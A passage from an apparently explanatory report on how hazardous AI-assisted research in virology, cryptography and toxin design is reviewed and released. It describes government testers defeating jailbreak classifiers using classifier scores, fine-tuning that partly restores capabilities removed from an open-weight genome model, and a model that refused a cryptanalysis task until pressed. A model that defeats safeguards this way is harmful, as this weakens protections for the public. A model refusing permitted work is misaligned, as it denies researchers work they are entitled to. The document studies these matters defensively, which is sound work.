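It is harder to establish who advised the team on whether to publish. King and colleagues thank 13 people for discussions and help with the manuscript, at least two of whom, B. Fane and D. Endy, had published research on the virus ΦX174. The acknowledgements don't identify anyone as an adviser on safety or security. King and colleagues recommend that future groups designing whole genomes consult safety and security professionals throughout the project, but they don't say whether they did so themselves.

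The team submitted the paper to *Science* on September 12, 2025, and posted a preprint that month, so any advice from the journal would have come too late to keep the work private. *Science* accepted the paper on June 2, 2026, and published it on August 6. By then other people had adapted the open model for new tasks, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*.

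Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who did not take part in the study, told Zimmer that the developers' decision to leave out the dangerous viruses was commendable because "they don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing". That exaggerates a little, since more than 160 scientists, including the ESM team, had signed community commitments on responsible protein design. But those commitments don't specify which genomes to leave out, and Hanke was right about official rules. A week before the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health had introduced a policy against experiments that would make biological agents more harmful, but the agency said that it does not prohibit computer-based research unless it involves "an entity of concern". Officials can easily classify a natural virus such as smallpox, but Hanke said that scientists have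 no agreed way to judge one that an AI model has invented.

Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio told Scientific American that developers often lack official guidance and that nobody requires them to be careful. "Currently we're running on a lot of goodwill," he said.

*Science* published a commentary by Hanke and his colleague Thomas Inglesby alongside the paper. They recommended adapting existing safety frameworks to AI-designed genomes and excluding sensitive viral sequences from training data, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They also wrote that nobody should use such data to generate genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. The commentary is the clearest outside judgement of the work's hazards, and it appeared almost eleven months after the preprint.

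### How well data exclusion holds

Arc wrote in 2025 that the exclusions prevented "both accidental and intentional misuse" of Evo for designing pathogens. Later evidence supports this claim better for accidental misuse than for intentional misuse.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried to restore abilities that data exclusion had removed from Evo 2, and partly succeeded. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, the original model did no better than guessing (a score of 0.5), the modified model scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues concluded that data exclusion is unlikely to be a fully robust safeguard for a model that anyone can download and alter.

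A score of 0.59 is a small improvement, and an attacker would have done better with the specialised tool. The modified model also predicted the sequences of unfamiliar human viruses slightly better than a comparison model adapted to bacteriophages, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the researchers lacked the computing power to use the model at full length, which may have lowered its scores. They also tested only its predictions, not its ability to write viral genomes. Their experiment therefore shows that the safeguard can partly fail, but not how much an attacker would gain.

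King and colleagues make a narrower claim than Arc did. They write that the exclusions stop the *pretrained* Evo 2 models, meaning the models as Arc released them, from designing viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Black and colleagues' results are compatible with this narrower claim.

Black and colleagues also had to review their own paper for information hazards. They removed some details of their methods for that reason, and they share the code only on reasonable request. Hernandez-Boussard, one of the six authors, helped expose a weakness in a safeguard that her own laboratory had worked on. That is to her credit, although a test by people with no connection to Evo would be more convincing.

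Biologists still don't know how much data a developer needs to exclude. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that the relation between training data and a model's abilities is unclear. A model might be able to reproduce a particular dangerous virus only if it was trained on that virus, or it might derive the virus from a general collection of viral genomes, which would be harder to prevent.

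Some developers keep the viral data and decide for themselves that the risk is acceptable. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model trained on viral genomes. Its developers judge the biosecurity risk to be low, noting that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and about 1% infect mammals. These figures are useful, but they don't guarantee that the model has little ability with such viruses, for the reason Berke gave. An outside virologist could have challenged the argument before release.

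### The HAWK and AES papers

Anthropic's researchers were not expert enough to be sure that the results in their July 2026 cryptography papers were right.

In 2022, NIST asked for more signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a better attack. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain hidden symmetry in the grid if it could be found efficiently, but they had not established whether HAWK's grid had one that could be. Several copies of the model, working together, found one. One copy had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

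One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices, supervised the project over about a week. Most of the human input was project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

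The attack on the weakened version of AES cost about the same. The model initially refused to look for a better attack on the grounds that none was possible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to aim for something worth publishing. It then produced the attack in a week. Anthropic's researchers needed far longer to understand it, spending several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the claim and write the paper. A specialist in ciphers would presumably have needed much less time.

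Anthropic doesn't name the academics who confirmed the findings or say when they received the results, how much of the papers they read, or whether they found mistakes. It does name ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin as the universities that helped it build CryptanalysisBench, its set of code-breaking tests. Some of the people who worked on those tests may also have checked the two attacks, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this.

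The designers of HAWK learned of the attack in June, four to eight weeks before Anthropic published it on July 28 and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The delay was probably useful mainly because it let the designers examine the attack in private, since nobody uses HAWK yet and there were no users to protect. The designers know the scheme better than anyone and had a strong reason to look for an error, so they were unusually well qualified to judge whether the attack works. Anthropic does not report their response.

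Anthropic also discussed the implications with the government and industry partners who had received advance copies, but it mentions no changes that resulted.

Outside cryptographers could start checking the work on the day of publication. The HAWK paper comes with demonstration code that recovers a key from a deliberately weakened version of the scheme within hours, so sceptics can run it themselves. Nobody can run the AES attack, so cryptographers have to follow the argument on paper, and they may disagree about the size of the speed-up. Anthropic's range of 200 to 800 times reflects different ways of measuring it. Schneier (2026) drew attention to the work that evening in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* and called the results early but worth watching. His post helped other specialists find the papers, but he did not report checking the mathematics.

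Anthropic held back the details of several other attacks. One breaks a version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, that is reduced from 24 rounds to 13, and it runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company gave the main figures and promised the full results later. The reason it gave for the delay was that it did not yet understand the attack well enough, not that the attack was dangerous.

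### Checking a result and judging its release

Cryptographers can often settle whether an attack works, and CryptanalysisBench relies on computers to verify practical attacks automatically. Its 191 tasks include schemes that people have already broken, and five leading models broke between 65% and 86% of those. The models also found an attack and an error in a published security proof that the benchmark's developers believe are new.

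The reviewers of ESM3 had no equivalent test. They could learn how accurately the model predicted a protein's structure, but they had to estimate whether anyone would use it to cause harm and how much it would help someone who tried.

Scientists who read the virus paper disagreed widely about the risk. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* includes comments from Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. He thought the risk was lower than for ordinary language models because few of the designs worked and the researchers had to test each one in a laboratory. Simon Jackson, who studies bacteriophage therapy at Waikato University, said that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, which suggests that natural evolution helped finish the designs. Hanke was more worried and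 imagined someone asking a future model for a more dangerous influenza virus.

García Ojalvo and Hanke could both be right, because one was mainly judging the system in the paper and the other was thinking about its successors. A developer who asks about the risk of such a paper should therefore specify whether it means the risk from the current system or from later ones. Experiments on the 16 viruses couldn't show how much weight to give to models that don't exist yet.

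Even when experts can establish that a result is correct, they must judge separately whether to publish it. An early commenter on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praised the virus preprint's laboratory work but criticised the lack of a baseline for judging what the AI had contributed. This is a good scientific objection, and answering it would help readers assess the model, but an editor would still have to decide whether to release the genomes.

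In cryptography, confirming a result can make publication more dangerous. If academics had found a fatal error in the HAWK attack, Anthropic could have published it without helping any attacker. The confirmed attack was safe to publish because no one relies on HAWK. If the model had broken a signature scheme that banks use, the academics' confirmation would have been a strong argument for delay. The value of secrecy would also have depended on how soon someone else was likely to find the flaw, and anyone can download the weights of one of the five models tested on CryptanalysisBench. Experts on lattices have no special knowledge of how quickly banks replace software or what rival laboratories are doing.

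Anthropic acknowledges that it has not settled how to respond if a model finds a weakness with immediate consequences for systems in use. It wrote in July that researchers should consider the question, and that answering it would need input from academia, government and industry. It planned an academic workshop for the following weeks. The US National Security Agency later made its own request about cryptography research.

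Of the academics in these three cases, only the ESM3 reviewers are known to have been asked directly about release, since their criteria included whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Hernandez-Boussard's group helped put safeguards in place, and Anthropic's academics confirmed that the attacks were valid. Both groups may well have commented on publication too, but neither Arc nor Anthropic reports that anyone asked them to.

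The difference matters for the model's reasoning from the session in which it found the key idea, which Anthropic released with the AES paper. Anthropic's post also quotes the instructions that got the model to keep trying. The attack threatens nobody, but a record of how to get a model to do original code-breaking might help someone with a more vulnerable target. The record is also useful to defenders, and publishing it was probably reasonable. A cryptographer who had agreed to check the mathematics would have had no particular reason to consider whether the record could be misused.

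## Government agencies as reviewers

A cryptographer can confirm that an attack on a cipher works, but government agencies may also know whether a foreign intelligence service already has the attack and which military systems depend on the cipher. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test AI models for developers. In 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects the US government's own, reportedly went further and asked three AI companies to pause research on encryption.

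Nearly all the evidence on CAISI and UK AISI is about models. The encryption episode is mostly about research findings that the companies have so far kept out of any paper.

### What CAISI and UK AISI can offer

A government official with a security clearance can see classified information, including intelligence about what particular states and groups are actually trying. The official can compare that intelligence with a private consultant's estimate of what an attacker might try.

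CAISI can borrow experts from the rest of the US government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (the institute became CAISI in June 2025) describes the TRAINS taskforce, whose experts come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. An AI company would struggle to assemble that range of experts on its own, and it can't hire serving NSA code-breakers.

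Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with CAISI since August 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and "targeted research" on what models can do and how to secure them. They allow testing in classified settings, and CAISI can receive models with their safeguards removed. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Microsoft made a parallel agreement with UK AISI.

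NIST's announcement does not seem to cover papers. It mentions models and research but not the review of manuscripts, and "targeted research" most naturally means studies that CAISI carries out with a company. A lab could still show officials a draft. Anthropic did this with its HAWK and AES papers but did not say which agency read them.

### The tests of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary testing with the two agencies. They tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the programs Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The testing covered models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the agencies found weaknesses both before and after release.

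Anthropic gave the testers far more access and information than an ordinary attacker would have. They received prototypes of the safeguards before launch and models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave them details of how the safeguards were built, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its content rules, including specific requests that the classifiers should block.

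The testers could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt. With the scores, a tester who would otherwise learn only that an attack failed can tell whether a small change brought it closer to working, and can improve it step by step. The agencies and Anthropic were in touch daily during critical phases.

The government teams found several ways to hide harmful requests from the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of the flaws individually. It rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak (an attack that works on many different requests), because it judged that a patch would leave the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a strong one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published the account.

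The agencies clearly improved the safeguards, but they may not have needed government expertise to do it. Every specific flaw Anthropic lists involves getting past a filter, which good private red teamers also do. Anthropic praises the agencies' knowledge of intelligence analysis and says they helped it see where its assumptions about threats needed more evidence, but it gives no example of a finding that depended on secret information. Such examples may exist and be classified. For now, the case supports giving testers deep access over many months more strongly than it supports using government testers.

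It is also weak evidence of how either agency would review a paper, because reviewers cannot test a manuscript as quickly as they can try a jailbreak, and nobody can recall a paper after it is published.

### How the encryption pause began

The US government was already worried about encryption before the episode became public. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers.

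What is known about the private conversations between the administration and the labs comes mainly from journalists' unnamed sources. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) dates these conversations to that summer. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

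The companies later confirmed part of this on the record. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, not in programming errors, so they have always existed. Both companies said they reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say which agency they told first, or on what date.

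The request to pause has weaker support. VandeHei attributes it to the Trump administration and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a December 6 Reuters report, relies on two anonymous people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October. Google's work came to a near standstill in November.

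The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but the New York Times and The Information had also reported pauses, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role when the subject came up on a podcast. Some kind of pause very probably took place, though its dates and scope are much less certain. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, summarises the Reuters report but dates the order to stop to the week of the public warning, which can't be right if Anthropic had already stopped in October.

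Anthropic also published new cryptography papers on November 30, during its supposed pause. They concerned lattices, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards, and included a theoretical attack. The pause may have covered only encryption in wide use, or the research may have been finished before October. The joint statement mentions these papers only to say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to them, so it is unknown whether the NSA reviewed them before publication.

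### The December warnings

On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint statement on the AI companies' discoveries about encryption in current use. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they still wanted industry and government to upgrade digital infrastructure quickly.

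The NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In accompanying guidance, it told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used on websites, according to Matishak and Martin. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that the agency also urged them to build systems that let them swap algorithms easily, ahead of a January 1 deadline in its existing rules.

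Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster transition the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". The agency did not say which systems the discoveries affected.

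NIST, which sets the civilian standards, added little in a short statement the next day. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) gives a critical account of it. NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its own post-quantum standards, and it promised an earlier date for retiring older ones. The statement named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private disclosures. NIST therefore reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers publicly, but only after publication.

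The public had to guess the rest. Cloudflare's chief executive said the government had briefed his company, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods for securing web traffic, were both affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a widely used family of elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, citing a source he considered reliable, reported that one curve in that family was "broken", but pointed out that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken because an attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is impractical.

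There was no official confirmation that either man was right, but Valsorda's inference shows how hard it is to warn people about a secret flaw. Operators need to be told which methods to replace, but that list also shows attackers where to look. Knowing that can save an attacker a good deal of effort, even without the details of how the attack works, which the companies withheld.

By the weekend the government and the companies were trying to calm people down. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, took their title from an unnamed US official, who also said that nobody was draining bank accounts. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, publicly called on the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord. Six AI companies had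 signed the accord on September 29, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, which falls well short of a promise to let an intelligence agency review research.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in the December 5 statement that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than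 previously planned.

### The reported rules and the rejected models

The NSA is considering restrictions, according to the two people who spoke to Reuters. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would also be the first to see any significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking.

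The anonymous sources said the NSA had shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the government intended them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment. No official has confirmed the proposed clearance rule to Reuters or publicly defended it in detail.

The second proposal overlaps with steps that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced and are already taking to make it harder for users to develop such attacks. The other two would go much further. Governments often require clearances for private employees who work on secret government projects, but they have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

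VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He adds that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", attributing those decisions to the administration as a whole rather than to the NSA. He names no source, model, company or date.

The claim is best treated as unconfirmed. It could describe anything from a formal refusal to an official persuading a company by phone to delay. CAISI's published agreements are voluntary, so a power to reject models would have to come from elsewhere, or from pressure that companies feel unable to resist. The NSA's reported role is plausible because TRAINS includes NSA experts. But VandeHei overstates that role in calling the NSA the only federal agency capable of red-teaming top models. CAISI's work on Anthropic's classifiers is evidence against that,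 although the NSA is probably the only agency that could judge a new attack on encryption.

### Arguments for government review

Altman called research on code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. His argument is persuasive because a cryptographic flaw affects many people who have no relationship with the company that found it. A company can weigh the risks to its own customers, but it has no good way to learn whether a foreign intelligence service is already using the flaw or which defence systems would take ten years to repair.

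A government can also coordinate the repair. No single vendor can patch a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method, so someone may have to persuade thousands of organisations to stop using it. The NSA told military contractors to remove one such method, an instruction an AI company could not have given, and the details of the attack stayed secret while it did so.

Theft is the other main concern. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. VandeHei also points out that the labs secure and police themselves. A pause reduces the amount of dangerous research available to steal.

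A pause in the research would leave the models in place. A thief who obtained a model that can find these weaknesses could repeat the research without the labs' notes, given enough computing power. Fear of theft is therefore at least as strong a reason to improve security around the models as it is to pause. It only partly justifies clearances, since screening employees may keep out some spies but does nothing about remote hacking.

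### Arguments against it

Critics argue that restrictions would delay repairs without stopping anyone else from finding the same flaws. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The joint statement cites the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately within months, which is good evidence for her view, and a third company may soon do the same.

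One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, Anthropic would have lost almost two thirds of its lead. The comparison is rough, because the pause affected one area of research while the 90-day estimate covers models in general, and a Chinese lab would have to choose to work on encryption. Even so, keeping a secret for only a few months is useful only if defenders make repairs in that time.

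In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) explains why the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to such restrictions. He argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. In his view, encryption is secure because of open research and responsible disclosure.

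His first historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that would have let US agencies hold keys to people's communications. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious vulnerability that the government had missed, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the system. The parallel is imperfect because the Clipper Chip was about reading private messages, while the new proposals are about controlling research. But a clearance rule might keep the next outsider like Blaze from working on the problem.

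Castro also gives a more closely related example. In 2013 the Snowden leaks revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard used in generating cryptographic keys. NIST later withdrew the standard. Companies that now send their discoveries to the NSA are dealing with an agency that once weakened the kind of protection it is asking them to strengthen.

The NSA's two jobs conflict because an unrepaired flaw is useful to its code-breakers but dangerous to the people it protects. Soghoian told Reuters that one can never be sure whether "the sword or the shield" is making the agency's decisions. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

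He also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. If it did, and kept quiet to exploit them, it deprived everyone else of years to prepare. He offers no evidence that it knew, and says only people with access to classified information could answer. As far as is publicly known, the NSA acted defensively in this episode. It urged its own operators to abandon vulnerable methods and issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

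A first look is much less troubling without a clearance rule. A company that has reported a flaw to the NSA can still tell the people who need to repair it. If the government then classifies the finding, the company may no longer be free to tell them, and the NSA can decide alone whether to fix the flaw or use it. One of the Reuters sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for American staff.

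Secrecy had already made outside review harder in December. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak. Other cryptographers had little to examine, so they could not correct the rumours or say how urgent the repairs were. He worries that frightened organisations will bring down important systems by rushing upgrades that normally take years of planning.

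ITIF published its objection on December 7, a day after the Reuters report. The nearest thing to an official reply is Clayton's earlier statement that cooperation between the companies and the government is "essential" to commercial leadership and national security. This supports sharing findings, which Castro also accepts in the form of responsible disclosure, but it doesn't address the delays, the foreign researchers or the NSA's conflicting jobs.

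There seems to be a strong case for telling the government early, but only a weak one for clearances on the evidence so far. A fixed deadline would address much of the concern about giving the NSA a first look. The agency could examine a finding for a set number of weeks, and then the company could tell the standards bodies and software makers unless a body outside the intelligence agencies agreed to a delay. NIST would need to see the finding at the same time as the NSA, since NIST has to replace the standard.

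### Governments outside the US and UK

The European Union relies on law, while the US relies mostly on voluntary agreements. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models, request access to them and bring in independent experts to test them. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or fine its developer. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

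These powers apply to models, and the act has no procedure for reviewing manuscripts. It also exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. The act gives European officials little basis for blocking a paper they consider too dangerous to publish, such as one on encryption.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada have AI safety institutes that belong to an international network alongside CAISI and UK AISI. Members have jointly tested models. The network gives smaller countries some access to expertise they might not be able to afford alone, although classified knowledge is much harder to share across borders than test questions.

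Several governments also have an interest in weak encryption. Castro notes that a 2018 Australian law lets authorities compel technology companies to give technical assistance. A Canadian bill with new requirements for some service providers passed the Senate on December 3, 2026, and returned to the House of Commons. Neither measure is about reviewing research, but an AI company that took its findings to another government to avoid the NSA's conflict of interest could easily run into a similar one there.

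## Confidentiality agreements, controlled access and security clearances

Reviewers have to see the dangerous part of a paper to judge it, so each reviewer a lab consults is another person who might leak it. If each had a 1% chance of leaking a manuscript, carelessly or deliberately, a lab that consulted ten would face a risk of almost 10%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the real rate.

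Leaks happen even when a company has approved the recipients. In February 2023 Meta sent its language model LLaMA to selected outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame human and technical errors made worse by weak protection.

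If a lab removes the most dangerous parts of a paper before review, the reviewers have to rely on the lab's own judgement about what is dangerous, which is the judgement it wanted help with. The lab can instead show them the whole paper and reduce the risk that they leak or misuse it. It can have them sign confidentiality agreements, keep the files under its own control, or choose reviewers who already hold government security clearances.

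### Microsoft's toxin-redesign paper

The fullest public account of how a lab handled a hazardous manuscript concerns Microsoft's paper on AI-redesigned toxins, published in *Science* on October 2, 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous pathogens. In the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin and asked DNA companies to screen them. The software flagged almost none of them. Horvitz and Wittmann worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would be poisonous.

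Horvitz had prepared the result as a case study for a workshop that October. *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports his recollection that Greg McKelvey had the paper in his hand there and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." McKelvey was then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council. By Horvitz's account, this was advice rather than an order, and Microsoft followed it.

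Microsoft then had to decide whom to tell. It approached the chief executives and chief scientists of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's feature on the study. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, joined the group and asked how dangerous the information was and who could safely have it. Beal said "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind" people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, and the group reasoned that they were already close enough to the problem to be included.

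This rule was sensible because telling someone what they could find out in an afternoon adds little risk. It also favours the experts who are most useful as reviewers. It would work badly for a discovery that took years, because nobody outside the team would qualify. Twelve people from eight organisations signed the paper, so the group stayed fairly small.

Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security executives and borrowed their model of a computer emergency response team, a group that coordinates repairs after someone finds a serious software flaw. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two, and his team had written a paper within a month. Because a patch for ricin might fail on other proteins, the group extended the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, and the software makers improved their tools again.

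Around July 2024, the group told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The consortium now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Horvitz's Microsoft essay *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work, which fits these dates. Microsoft kept the finding from the public until the patches were widely used.

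*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to work like the originals. The team still had reason to be careful after the patch, because a list of the 3% that the tools missed would have been useful to an attacker.

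### Why *Science* wanted more detail

The paper appeared in *Science* about 15 months after the industry learned of the flaw. Wittmann estimated that the team spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to put in the paper and how to release it, far longer than it spent on the experiments.

Part of the delay came from consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave the team conflicting advice. Tessa Alexanian of the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), one of the paper's authors, recalls that some people wanted such information never to be shared, because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. Further consultation helped Microsoft understand the arguments, but the authors still had to make the decision.

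The team was cautious at first, and the preprint left out a good deal of information that is in the final paper. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz gave a milder account on the podcast, saying that the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. He told The Tech that this didn't surprise him, since the team wanted to prevent malicious people from replicating the work.

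The reviewers had a good case, because without the details other scientists couldn't check the result or find out whether their own screening tools had the same weakness. Data also made the warning more persuasive. Alexanian says protein designers who had signed the community commitments on responsible research found this paper more convincing than others on the subject, many of which gave little data, often for fear of information hazards.

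The reviewers also had to judge the paper without being given its most sensitive parts, the difficulty described at the start of this section. It is unclear from Microsoft's accounts whether the reviewers saw the restricted material before *Science* accepted the final version.

### How the IBBIS scheme works

The paper was published openly in *Science*, but IBBIS controls access to some of its data and code. Researchers who want the restricted material give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. The committee makes binding decisions about who gets the files, but it had no say over whether *Science* published the paper.

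To decide what to restrict, the authors asked what someone could do with each item and whether releasing it would make harm easier, given what was already public. Alexanian says this comparison allowed them to publish more than they would have otherwise. They ended up with three restricted tiers:

- the altered protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of whether the screening tools had caught them
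- the code for the whole process

The scheme's starting assumption is that most people who ask should get access. An applicant needs an affiliation with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can reply if they think it made a mistake.

The arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify material once the risk subsides, and to hand its duties to another trusted organisation if it can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review in perpetuity, modelled on a Stanford study of AI funded for at least a hundred years. Microsoft has not disclosed the endowment's size in its accounts of the scheme.

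Evidence about how well the process works is scarce. Microsoft's accounts date from the launch and contain no figures on requests, and IBBIS does not seem to have published how many people have applied since, how many it has refused or how long a decision takes. Those numbers would show whether the committee is a real check or a formality, and whether honest researchers find the process tolerable.

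The scheme probably does little to stop skilled attackers, who could rebuild the process from public tools. It mainly keeps less skilled attackers from getting a ready-made version. A leak from IBBIS would therefore be unfortunate but not disastrous, and the level of protection seems proportionate. Data that nobody could easily rebuild would need stronger protection than a signed agreement, because an impostor who plans to misuse it won't be deterred by having to break a contract.

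Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Alexanian said in 2025 that others with hazardous findings in AI and biology were already discussing a similar process with IBBIS. Diggans wanted the study repeated every six months, because the AI tools it tested were by then two years old.

The next disclosure may be quicker because a consortium of biosecurity organisations has drawn up data-sharing agreements. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes these agreements, which are based on standard practice in computer security. The consortium's members have already coordinated their response to a second study, led by Ben-Gurion University. The paper also notes that an ordinary software flaw often affects one company's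 product, whereas weaknesses in DNA screening tend to appear in several tools at once, so a researcher has to tell many competing firms at about the same time. Agreeing on the terms beforehand is especially valuable in that situation.

### Controlled access to biological models and data

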